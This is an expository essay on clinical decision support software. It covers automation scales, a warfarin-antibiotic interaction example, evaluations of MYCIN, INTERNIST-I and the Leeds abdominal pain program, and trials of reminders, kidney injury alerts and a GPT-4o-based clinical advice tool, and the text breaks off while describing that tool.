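# Clinical Decision Support and AI Autonomy: What Fifty Years of Medical Software Show About Recommending and Acting

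## Recommending, acting and the steps between

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Wright (2007), in *SANDS*, a dissertation on how hospitals might share such software, describes a typical case in which a physician prescribes aspirin to a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, and the screen shows a warning about bleeding. CDS also includes reminders about overdue vaccinations, lists of possible diagnoses, and links from a diagnosis to the current guideline. In all of these, the software only shows a message, and a person decides what to do about it.

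Closed-loop devices go further and treat the patient. They measure the patient, adjust treatment and measure again without anyone approving each step. Some insulin pumps, for example, set their dose from a glucose sensor's readings. Several arrangements fall between software that only shows a message and a pump that adjusts its own dose, and much of the argument about how far to trust medical software is about these.

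### Orders, alerts and overrides

Most CDS now runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps patient data and enters orders. In order entry, clinicians type prescriptions and tests into a computer, which can check each one as they enter it. In the traditional design, as Sutton, Pincock and colleagues explain in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (2020), the program matches a patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge, usually if-then rules, and presents the result to the clinician. Newer systems replace the hand-written rules with patterns that machine learning finds in data, which makes their answers harder to explain. Either kind of system can be limited to making suggestions or allowed to act on its answers, for example by controlling a pump.

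An alert is a warning or suggestion that the software shows without being asked. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, separate passive alerts, which appear on the screen and need no answer, from interruptive ones, which hold up the work until the clinician responds. Of the 69 studies they reviewed, 56 tested only interruptive alerts.

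An override is a clinician's decision to proceed despite an alert. For example, *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes a pop-up opioid warning that makes the prescriber either override it and continue or cancel the prescription. An override can be justified, because the clinician may know something that the rule leaves out. It counts as appropriate if expert reviewers later judge it clinically right. But when too many alerts are unhelpful, clinicians start to dismiss the important ones too, which is known as alert fatigue.

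Software can also steer an order without showing a warning, by setting a default that takes effect unless the clinician changes it. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, some record systems began to offer a pre-filled amount, typically enough for three, five or seven days, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*.

A hard stop blocks an order unless a set condition is met, but writers use the term loosely. The North Carolina study applies it to any alert that a prescriber has to answer before moving on, while *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves it for a block that takes real effort to lift, such as one that requires a call to a pharmacist. The stricter sense is more useful because having to make a phone call is a very different obstacle from having to click.

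"Closed loop" has a second meaning. Sutton and colleagues use it for a hospital medication chain in which connected computers handle prescribing, transcribing, dispensing and administering, with a barcode check at the bedside. People still choose the treatment, so such a chain is not a closed-loop device.

### A scale for the division of labour

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how an operator on the surface could control a distant machine with sensors and a mechanical arm. The operator could steer every movement by hand, or hand the computer a short job such as unscrewing a nut, watch, and step in if it went wrong. Sheridan and Verplank graded the possible arrangements in ten levels. Later authors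 have reworded them, among them SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference. In outline they run:

1. The computer gives no help and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a range of options.
3. The computer ranks the options or cuts them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer leaves the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
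7. The computer acts and always reports.
8. The computer acts and reports only on request.
9. The computer acts and reports only when its own program calls for a report.
10. The computer chooses and acts without regard to the human.

The largest change comes between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 on the computer's choice takes effect even if the human does nothing. Level 5 requires prior approval, meaning that a human must agree to the software's decision before it takes effect. Level 7 allows only later review, in which a human checks some or all decisions afterwards. SKYbrary places the decision tools then being introduced for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5, and most CDS belongs in the same range. Scales of this kind remain popular. Recent examples include the levels of activity that the US Food and Drug Administration set out in 2026 and the autonomy levels that researchers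 propose for AI agents.

However, a single number per system hides differences between its functions. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Each function can be automated to a different level.

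Medical software can automate one step heavily and another very little. INTERNIST-I, an early diagnostic program for all of internal medicine, automated the analysis of a case but almost none of the information gathering. Wright notes that a doctor could need well over an hour to type in one patient's information. COMPAS, a program at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, had a high level of automation in gathering, analysis and choice, but a low level in carrying out. It used laboratory values, past ventilator settings and clinical observations to work through a breathing-support protocol too complex for any human to follow in full, then recommended the next change to the ventilator. An electronic dispensing cabinet is low on choice and high on carrying out, because it releases the drug that somebody else ordered.

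The functions also have different requirements. Gathering information requires access to the data, and analyzing it requires medical knowledge. Choosing an action is harder to automate well because it means weighing one harm against another, sometimes according to what the patient wants. Carrying out the action requires comparatively little intelligence, but automating it removes a person's last chance to catch an earlier mistake.

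### One prescription, step by step

A 74-year-old man taking the blood thinner warfarin has a urinary tract infection, and his doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic known in many countries as cotrimoxazole. Patient Care's *A Caveat About Treating UTIs in Older Patients Who Take Warfarin* explains that the antibiotic can slow the breakdown of warfarin in the body, so warfarin acts more strongly and the patient bleeds more easily.

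The danger is well documented. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 134,637 people in Ontario, aged 66 or older, who had taken warfarin continuously for at least 180 days. During the study, 2,151 of them (1.6%) went into hospital with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The researchers compared each of these patients with up to ten others of the same age and sex who had not bled. Those who bled were nearly four times as likely to have received this antibiotic (adjusted odds ratio 3.84). The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but the interaction has a known mechanism. Still, most warfarin patients never had such a bleed, and some infections call for this antibiotic in particular. A warning about the pair therefore identifies a real risk, but the doctor may still be right to prescribe both.

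Software that detects the combination could respond in at least six ways.

| What the software does | Who decides | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the interaction beside the order | The doctor | The order goes through and the patient takes both drugs |
| Interrupts with an alert | The doctor, who must override or cancel | The order waits and the patient gets no antibiotic |
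| Preselects another antibiotic | The doctor, by signing the form or changing it | The form stays unsigned and the patient gets no antibiotic |
| Blocks the order | The software refuses this order; the doctor and pharmacist must find another way | The patient gets no antibiotic |
| Changes the order after 30 minutes unless the doctor objects | The software, subject to the doctor's veto | The patient gets the other antibiotic |
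| Changes the order at once and reports it | The software; the doctor can reverse it later | The patient gets the other antibiotic, and keeps getting it |

The note beside the order ranks very low on the ten-level scale because it proposes no action. It still requires a fair amount of automation, since the software has to check the medication list and identify the risk on its own. An alert uses the same analysis and calls for attention as well. If it also suggests a better drug, it reaches level 4.

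Preselection is level 5. The doctor formally has as much say as before, but if she signs a pre-filled form without reading it, she gets the software's choice, whereas clicking through an unread alert keeps her original order. Preselection also requires more medical knowledge than a warning does. In the Ontario data, ciprofloxacin, another common choice for urinary infections, had an odds ratio of 1.94, according to Patient Care, so an obvious substitute may carry some of the same risk. A good replacement also has to suit the patient's allergies and kidney function and work against the bacterium.

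The block fits the scale badly because a hard stop lets the software block the human's order, whereas at level 6 the human can veto the machine's action. A hard stop rules out one treatment without choosing another, so it works only if somebody follows up promptly. An untreated infection can be dangerous too. In a trial of a nearly hard stop on this same pair of drugs, four patients had their treatment delayed, although Penn Medicine reported that none came to harm.

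In the last two rows, the software chooses the treatment. The veto window is a safeguard only if the doctor sees the message in time, and a doctor at a desk is more likely to see it within thirty minutes than one in an operating theatre. When the software reports only after making the change, the doctor has no chance to veto it first, and the patient may have swallowed the first dose before anyone reads the report.

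Prescribing software can approach this level when the choice is narrow enough. German hospitals often switch incoming patients from their usual drugs to equivalents on the hospital's own list. Sutton and colleagues describe how Heidelberg's hospital found that one in five of these substitutions was wrong, then built an algorithm that could make the switch automatically in 91.6% of 202 cases, with no errors. Swapping a drug for a listed equivalent is a much more closely defined task than choosing an antibiotic for a man on warfarin, and 202 cases are too few to rule out rare mistakes. The comparison still matters because the manual process had a high error rate.

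### How the software came to be in a position to act

Software can give any of the six responses only if it can read the order and the medication list, and for a long time it could not. Wright and Dean Sittig divide the history of CDS into four phases. The standalone phase began in 1959, when Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published a probabilistic model of diagnosis in *Science*. The programs that followed ran apart from other hospital systems, so a doctor had to seek one out and type in the case. From 1967 developers built decision support into clinical systems, first with HELP at LDS Hospital, and the software could now use stored data and warn a doctor who had not asked. But the rules were tied to the system they were built into, so other hospitals could not easily adopt them. The standards phase began in 1989 with the Arden Syntax, a common format for writing such rules. Hospitals still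 used different names for the same data, such as "Serum Potassium" and "K+", so a person had to match them. In the service models that followed from 2005, the hospital's system sends a query to separate decision support software and gets advice back. The National Academies describe how Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later offered such services to users across the United States. Over the four phases, developers automated more of the work of bringing patient data and medical knowledge together, but left open how much authority the software should have over the order.

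### Acting against advising

Advice and action fail in different cases. Suppose that a share *p* of the software's alerts point to a real problem, which is their positive predictive value. Advice fails when the clinician overrides a correct alert; let *a* be the share of correct alerts that meet this fate. Action fails when the software changes a sound order that the clinician would have kept; let *b* be the share of false alerts that she would have overridden. If *H* is the average harm from leaving a dangerous order in place, and *C* the average harm from changing a sound one, then acting on every alert does less harm than advising when

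*p* × *a* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *C*

Whether acting is safer than recommending depends heavily on *p*. In an invented example, clinicians override half of the correct alerts and 90% of the false ones. If one alert in ten is correct, acting is safer only when a missed danger is more than 16 times as harmful as a needless change. If nine in ten are correct, acting is safer when a missed danger is more than a fifth as harmful as a needless change.

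The inequality is a simplification. It assumes that the software's replacement is good whenever the alert is correct, and that clinicians stay as watchful after the software takes over as before. It also leaves out the time a person takes to answer, which matters far more for a failing heart rhythm than for a vaccination. But it turns a dispute about trust into quantities that researchers can try to measure, for one kind of software and one kind of decision at a time, to determine when it is safer for software to act than to advise.

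## Early systems tested against specialists

From the 1970s on, several teams tested the accuracy of medical software by giving programs and doctors the same cases and comparing the results. Some programs matched or beat specialists, but most of these never reached routine use.

### How MYCIN worked

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the early 1970s to recommend antibiotics for severe infections. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the microbe, so the program had to work out which organisms were likely and choose drugs to cover them. It used about 600 if-then rules that the developers drew from specialists. In one rule, from a simplified teaching version, if the culture came from blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and the patient has serious burns, then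 the organism is *Pseudomonas*, with a strength of 0.4.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working from a possible conclusion back to the facts that would support it. To test for *Pseudomonas*, the program found the rules that ended in that conclusion and checked their conditions. If other rules could settle a condition, it ran those first. If none could, it prompted the doctor for the answer. The program therefore controlled the conversation, and most answers needed only a word or two. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the developers' retrospective chapter on the project, explains that they chose this method largely to avoid interpreting free text. The drawback was that a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to prompt for it.

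Each conclusion carried a certainty factor between −1 (false) and +1 (true), with 0 for no evidence either way. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

*x* + *y* × (1 − *x*)

Two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule adds 40% of the difference between 0.6 and 1, so the total rises with each supporting rule but never passes 1. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total.

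The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, so if both rest on the same symptom, that symptom counts twice. Some critics thought ordinary probability theory would have worked better. The developers replied that it required either unrealistic assumptions of independence or more conditional probabilities than experts could supply. The dispute mattered less in practice than in theory. MYCIN's performance hardly changed when the developers varied the numbers, so it apparently depended mainly on the content of the rules.

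### Ten cases of meningitis

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed with each other about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with the first problem by hiding who had written each prescription.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Written summaries of the cases went to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. The human participants could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription. Eight specialists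 from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for every case, without knowing that a computer had written one of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
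| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN also chose a drug that worked against the microbe in every case where such a drug existed. The treating doctors and three of the faculty specialists did too, but the treating doctors did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

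The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists, but not that it was better than the best of them, since only two ratings out of 80 separated the two and there were only ten patients. The judges also disagreed considerably. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges would have done. The other four would have added a second drug, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. When experts differ this much, a score of 65% may be close to the best anyone could achieve.

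### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, which its developers attributed mainly to the work it required. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking MYCIN to those computers but lacked the resources, and doubted that a shared research machine could serve clinicians reliably. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and saw little reason to make the effort.

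*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* adds less flattering reasons. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the developers had become more interested in building a new system. Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

Typing and time explain why MYCIN never entered clinical use better than liability does. Other accounts emphasise that nobody knew who would be responsible if a doctor followed the program and the patient died. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the matters still to settle, but the developers did not give them as a reason for stopping, and MYCIN never got far enough for a court or an insurer to object. The team's next program, ONCOCIN, gave advice on cancer treatment under the same unsettled law,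 and it did enter a clinic once the developers had made it quick to use. The comparison is imperfect because ONCOCIN had an easier task, with written treatment plans already available for its patients.

### Diagnosis across internal medicine

MYCIN covered a small field, while INTERNIST-I, built at the University of Pittsburgh, held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. For each disease, it added between 1 and 80 points for a finding that suggested the disease, depending on how strongly it did so. It subtracted up to 30 points for an expected finding that the patient lacked, and up to 40 for a finding that the disease could not explain.

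The profile of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, gives 10 points for recent drinking, 10 for tenderness over the liver and 4 for jaundice, for a total of 24. Most people with the disease have a fever, so the absence of one subtracts 15 points and lowers the score to 9. One unexplained finding of medium importance subtracts another 10, leaving −1. The program settled on a disease only if its score was at least 90 points higher than that of every competing explanation of the same findings. Otherwise, it asked more questions.

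Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19 published teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 of them right, the hospital's clinicians 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for publication 35. The selection favoured the program, because the team had gone through 42 cases and dropped every one with a major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge base.

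INTERNIST-I's most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one patient, it attributed low blood potassium to brain dysfunction from liver disease, although low potassium helps bring on that condition. It then looked for no other cause. The program also could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared or withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

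In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner and colleagues (1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I, on 105 difficult cases. None was clearly the best. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases. The lists left out more than half of the diagnoses that specialists thought worth considering, which made them a poor substitute for a diagnostician. They may still be useful to one, because each program also proposed an average of about two relevant diagnoses per case that the specialists had not thought of.

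Randolph Miller, who helped to build INTERNIST-I, calls evaluations of this kind "in vitro". In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010), he defends them as a first step because they expose no patient to an untried program. They can measure the quality of a program's answers on selected cases. But a doctor has already done much of the medical work behind each case summary by taking the history, examining the patient and deciding what to write down. Because nobody acts on the answers, these tests also cannot show whether doctors would follow the advice, or whether patients would do better if they did.

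### Abdominal pain, from Leeds to eight hospitals

A program from Leeds, later known as AAPHelp, came closer to answering those questions. Hasman notes in a later commentary that the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues deliberately chose sudden abdominal pain as its subject. The problem was common, it had few likely causes, and an operation often showed the actual cause within hours.

During 1971 the team followed 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. A registrar (a surgeon in training) examined each patient, and the program calculated the most probable diagnosis from the findings. The treating doctors did not see the result. The program was right in 279 cases (91.8%) and the most senior doctor on the case in 242 (79.6%), even though the senior doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. Much of the difference came from patients whose pain had no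 serious cause. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 of these patients, while the program did so in six.

The doctors also improved during the study. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended in August 1972, the figures moved back towards their old levels. The researchers suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of recording findings for the computer. Such benefits may last only while doctors keep up the routine.

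*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later trial of the program in eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. This time the doctors could see the program's answers. Compared with the period before the program was introduced, the accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of inflamed appendices that had burst by the time of surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing requiring emergency surgery fell from 313 a year to 174. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

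These outcomes matter to patients, and the trends were similar across hospitals. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. Part of the gain in accuracy also came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The first doctor recorded none in 14% of cases during the baseline period, which counted as an error, and in 2% during the trial.

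Four of the centres tried to separate the effect of the computer from that of the paperwork. Doctors who only filled in a structured form raised their accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, while those who also had a computer reached 64.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the form, which prompted doctors to ask the right questions. The computer's calculation seems to have improved accuracy further, although the doctors who used it may also have taken more care.

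The program itself did worse than it had in Leeds. The diagnosis it rated most probable was correct in 68.2% of the cases doctors entered, or just over 70% counting the obvious cases they had not bothered to enter. The program relied on the doctors' findings, so their mistakes could make its diagnosis wrong. Adams and colleagues thought a lower figure understandable because more junior doctors were now examining the patients.

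A different mix of patients may also have contributed. AAPHelp used Bayes's theorem, which multiplies how common a disease is by how often it produces the patient's findings. Suppose that a certain sign appears in 80% of patients with appendicitis and in 40% of those with harmless pain. In the 1971 study, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain with no serious cause, so a patient with the sign would more likely have appendicitis (0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224, against 0.49 × 0.4 = 0.196). In the later trial, about 13% of patients had appendicitis, and at the three largest sites about 64% had harmless pain. With those proportions, harmless pain would be more likely (0.256 against 0.104), but a program still using the old ones would wrongly rank appendicitis first. The 1986 version drew on 6,000 patients from 13 countries, who may not have resembled those in any one British hospital. Developers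 of machine-learning models for hospitals still face this mismatch between the patients in their data and the patients being diagnosed.

Good results did not guarantee continued use. Seven health districts in north-west England adopted the system for a trial in 1987, but only two still used it routinely twelve months later, according to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), a study of what went wrong there.

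### From oracle to critic

By the time of the 1986 trial, some developers had begun to think they had given the computer the wrong role. Miller and Masarie argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that an overambitious idea of the program's role had helped to keep diagnostic systems out of practice. In the Greek Oracle model, which INTERNIST-I followed, the doctor supplies the data and the program delivers the answer. Miller later objected that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case becomes difficult. Under this model, they spend an hour or more entering facts into a program that makes no use of their own judgment.

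QMR used the same medical knowledge but left the doctor in charge. She could look up which findings best confirm a suspected disease, or enter a few puzzling findings and see what might connect them, usually within seconds or minutes. If she proposed a diagnosis, QMR critiqued it by listing the findings it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those worth checking next. This approach suits a program that often misses the right answer but sometimes suggests one the doctor has overlooked. Sales of QMR eventually faltered, however, and Miller suspects that buyers had received too little training.

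Doctors had already said they wanted an assistant. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate the importance of a consultation program's possible capabilities from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice ranked first, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and becoming the standard for acceptable practice ranked last, at −0.80. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

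The survey is better evidence of what doctors said than of what they would do. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, and nearly all had links to Stanford or another academic centre. They also gave a rating of only 0.35 to the demand that a program take little effort to learn or use. MYCIN met their first priority, which was that a program could explain its reasoning, but its developers gave up on clinical use largely because it took too much effort to use.

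ONCOCIN was designed with both lessons in mind. It helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow experimental chemotherapy plans, and went into limited use there in May 1981. Doctors already filled in a paper sheet at each visit, and the program put that sheet on a screen. Entering the data took five to seven minutes and replaced work they would have done by hand. ONCOCIN then recommended a treatment with a brief justification, and the doctor could accept or change the treatment. The program became more popular when the team added a printer that produced the visit note, so doctors no longer had to dictate one.

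The program's first version irritated doctors because it interrupted data entry with extra questions and required a reason for even trivial dose changes, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The developers moved the questions to a less obtrusive place and made them optional. They also asked cancer specialists how much each dose could vary without mattering, and the program no longer required a reason for changes within that range.

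The team then began work on a version that would critique the doctor's own plan and advise only on request. This reverses the usual order on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer suggests a plan and the human decides whether to accept it. This kind of system is less likely to lead a doctor into accepting a bad plan, because she has made her own first. But if it advises only when she asks, it cannot catch a mistake that she does not suspect.

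## Trials of reminders, defaults and blocked orders

In the 1970s Clement McDonald, a physician at Indiana University, tried a computer system that searched patients' records for problems and printed reminders for doctors without waiting for them to ask. He tested it in a controlled trial, and later researchers did the same for pop-up alerts, blocked orders and language models. These trials measured what doctors did with the advice, and some also followed the patients.

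### Reminders and the limits of attention

*Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (McDonald, 1976) used simple rules. For example, if a patient took a diuretic, the computer prompted the doctor to check the patient's blood potassium. Other reminders suggested looking into a symptom or changing a treatment, and many concerned drug side effects.

According to *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, a later commentary, one group of residents received the printed reminders in their clinic for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. McDonald counted the events for which a rule called for action and checked how often the doctor took it. Doctors responded to 51% of 327 events with reminders and 22% of 385 events without them.

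McDonald thought that many of the errors came from "man's limitations as a data processor" and that better training would not cure them. His results fit this explanation. Third-year residents did not do significantly better than first-years. Which group had the reminders first also made no significant difference, so there was no sign that doctors kept applying the rules once the reminders stopped. Most of them presumably knew that diuretics can lower potassium but didn't think of it during the visit.

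A second trial, reported in *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), supports the same view. Some reminders included references to the medical literature, and copies of the articles were kept close at hand. Reminders again raised the response rate, but the references made no significant difference to it and did not lead the physicians to read any of the articles. This fits poorly with the survey in which doctors ranked a program's ability to explain itself above everything else, although a citation is a poor substitute for an explanation of the case in front of them.

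Even with reminders, doctors did not respond to about half of the events, probably for good reasons in some cases. The 1976 result is about what doctors did and does not show how their patients fared.

Two well-known studies from 1998 measured medication errors, an outcome closer to patient harm. David Bates and colleagues studied order entry at a Boston hospital, and Scott Evans and colleagues studied a program at LDS Hospital that helped doctors choose antibiotics. Both teams reported fewer errors after the hospital introduced the software. But both compared the periods before and after, without a control group over the same months, so other improvements in the hospitals may explain part of the change. The abdominal pain study in eight British centres had the same weakness.

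### The average effect

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) gives the best estimate of what CDS usually achieves. It pools 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, with 1.2 million patients and nearly 11,000 clinicians. On average, CDS raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The median share in the control groups was 39.4%, so a typical system would raise it to about 45%, leaving more than half of patients without the recommended care.

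The effect on health was much smaller. In the thirty trials that reported clinical results such as bleeding, death or reaching a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. If an extra 5.8% of patients receive a treatment that helps one in twenty of those who get it, about 0.3% of all patients (0.058 × 0.05) will benefit, which makes the small improvement less surprising. A trial would need a very large number of patients to detect that. A small gain may still be worth having when the software is cheap and the treatment is something like a vaccination.

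The reported gains also varied widely around the average. They were 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials, and 62 points in one. Kwan and colleagues compared systems with and without various features to find out why.

| Feature of the software | Extra improvement, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians must acknowledge the advice and give a reason for not following it | 4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
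| Clinicians can carry out the advice from within the tool | 4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| The advice interrupts other work | 3.2 | −0.4 to 6.7 |
| The advice appears without a click | 2.4 | −3.5 to 8.2 |
| The designers considered alert fatigue | 1.7 | −3.5 to 6.8 |
| The software recommends an action | 0.0 | −4.4 to 4.5 |

The two features with the clearest effects are requiring clinicians to give a reason for refusing a recommendation, which makes refusing more work, and including a button that places the recommended order, which makes agreeing easier. However, these effects come from comparisons between trials, and hospitals that require reasons may differ from others in many other ways.

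The results only partly match an influential earlier review. In 2005 Kensaku Kawamoto and colleagues linked success to advice that comes from a computer, appears automatically, arrives at the time and place of the clinician's decision, and recommends an action instead of only assessing the patient. In the newer analysis, automatic delivery had an uncertain advantage and recommending an action had none. Kawamoto's team looked at whether a system had worked and Kwan's at the size of its effect, which may explain some of the disagreement. Kwan and colleagues concluded that the conditions for a large improvement remain undefined.

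One likely reason for the small average is that clinicians often don't use the software. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, put average uptake at 34.2%, and only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake. Another reason is that hospitals tend to choose pop-ups because they are easy to install. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a message that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. A reminder about antibiotic resistance doesn't reassure a doctor who is afraid that a very sick patient will get worse.

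An editorial on these results, summarised in the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, attributed the disappointing performance to the difficulty of building good decision support inside commercial record systems. The trial data provide little evidence for this explanation. Systems built on Epic, the most common commercial record system in the trials, did slightly better than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance.

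### Kidney alerts that did not help

Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, seems well suited to alerts. It causes no symptoms of its own, and clinicians document it in fewer than half of the patients who have it. A computer can detect it from routine measurements of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. An alert should therefore help if the problem is that clinicians overlook the condition.

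Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested pop-up alerts on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software randomly assigned each patient to the alert group or to usual care. When a clinician who could write orders opened the record of a patient in the alert group, a pop-up offered to add acute kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of low-risk tests. For patients in usual care, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it.

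The alerts changed care a little. Clinicians listed the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63.0% under usual care, and ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%. But patients in the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those under usual care.

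The results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 under usual care (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but that difference could easily be chance.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these deaths. The software assigned patients at random, and before alerts began at any of the hospitals where harm later appeared, the researchers had already planned to examine each hospital separately. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and the two non-teaching hospitals had a total of just 765 patients. With six hospitals and several outcomes to compare, a striking difference will sometimes occur by chance. I would treat the finding as a serious warning that needs another trial to confirm it.

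Nobody has explained the deaths either. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, wondered whether clinicians gave too much fluid or were distracted by the alerts, but he told Medical Xpress (2021) that his team had no "one clear culprit". The fluid explanation is plausible because 44% of the patients had heart failure, which makes extra fluid dangerous. The researchers had left fluids out of the linked orders for safety, but clinicians still ordered more of them. However, the measured changes in care did not appear to account for the deaths.

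The lack of benefit is easier to understand, because acute kidney injury has many causes and no treatment that works for all of them, whereas low potassium from a diuretic has a fairly obvious remedy. The alert drew clinicians' attention to the injury but didn't include instructions for treating it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to address this in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* by combining an alert with a bundle of recommended care. In their trial of 2,208 patients, clinicians diagnosed and treated the condition more often, but patients again did no better.

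The wider evidence is slightly more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, but kidney injury progressed less often when clinicians received alerts.

The Yale trial also shows how easily a hospital could miss this sort of harm. The ethics boards had classified the alert as minimal risk and waived the requirement for patients' consent. During the trial, the safety monitors examined only the combined results from all the hospitals, which could hide a problem at two small ones. Most hospitals that install an alert have no control group.

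### Graded alerts from a language model

Rules like McDonald's cover only the problems that somebody thought to write down. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, can read a clinician's notes and comment on almost any visit. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that does this, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients on their own.

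In an early version, clinicians had to press a button for advice and did so in only about 60% of visits. The later version runs in the background. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

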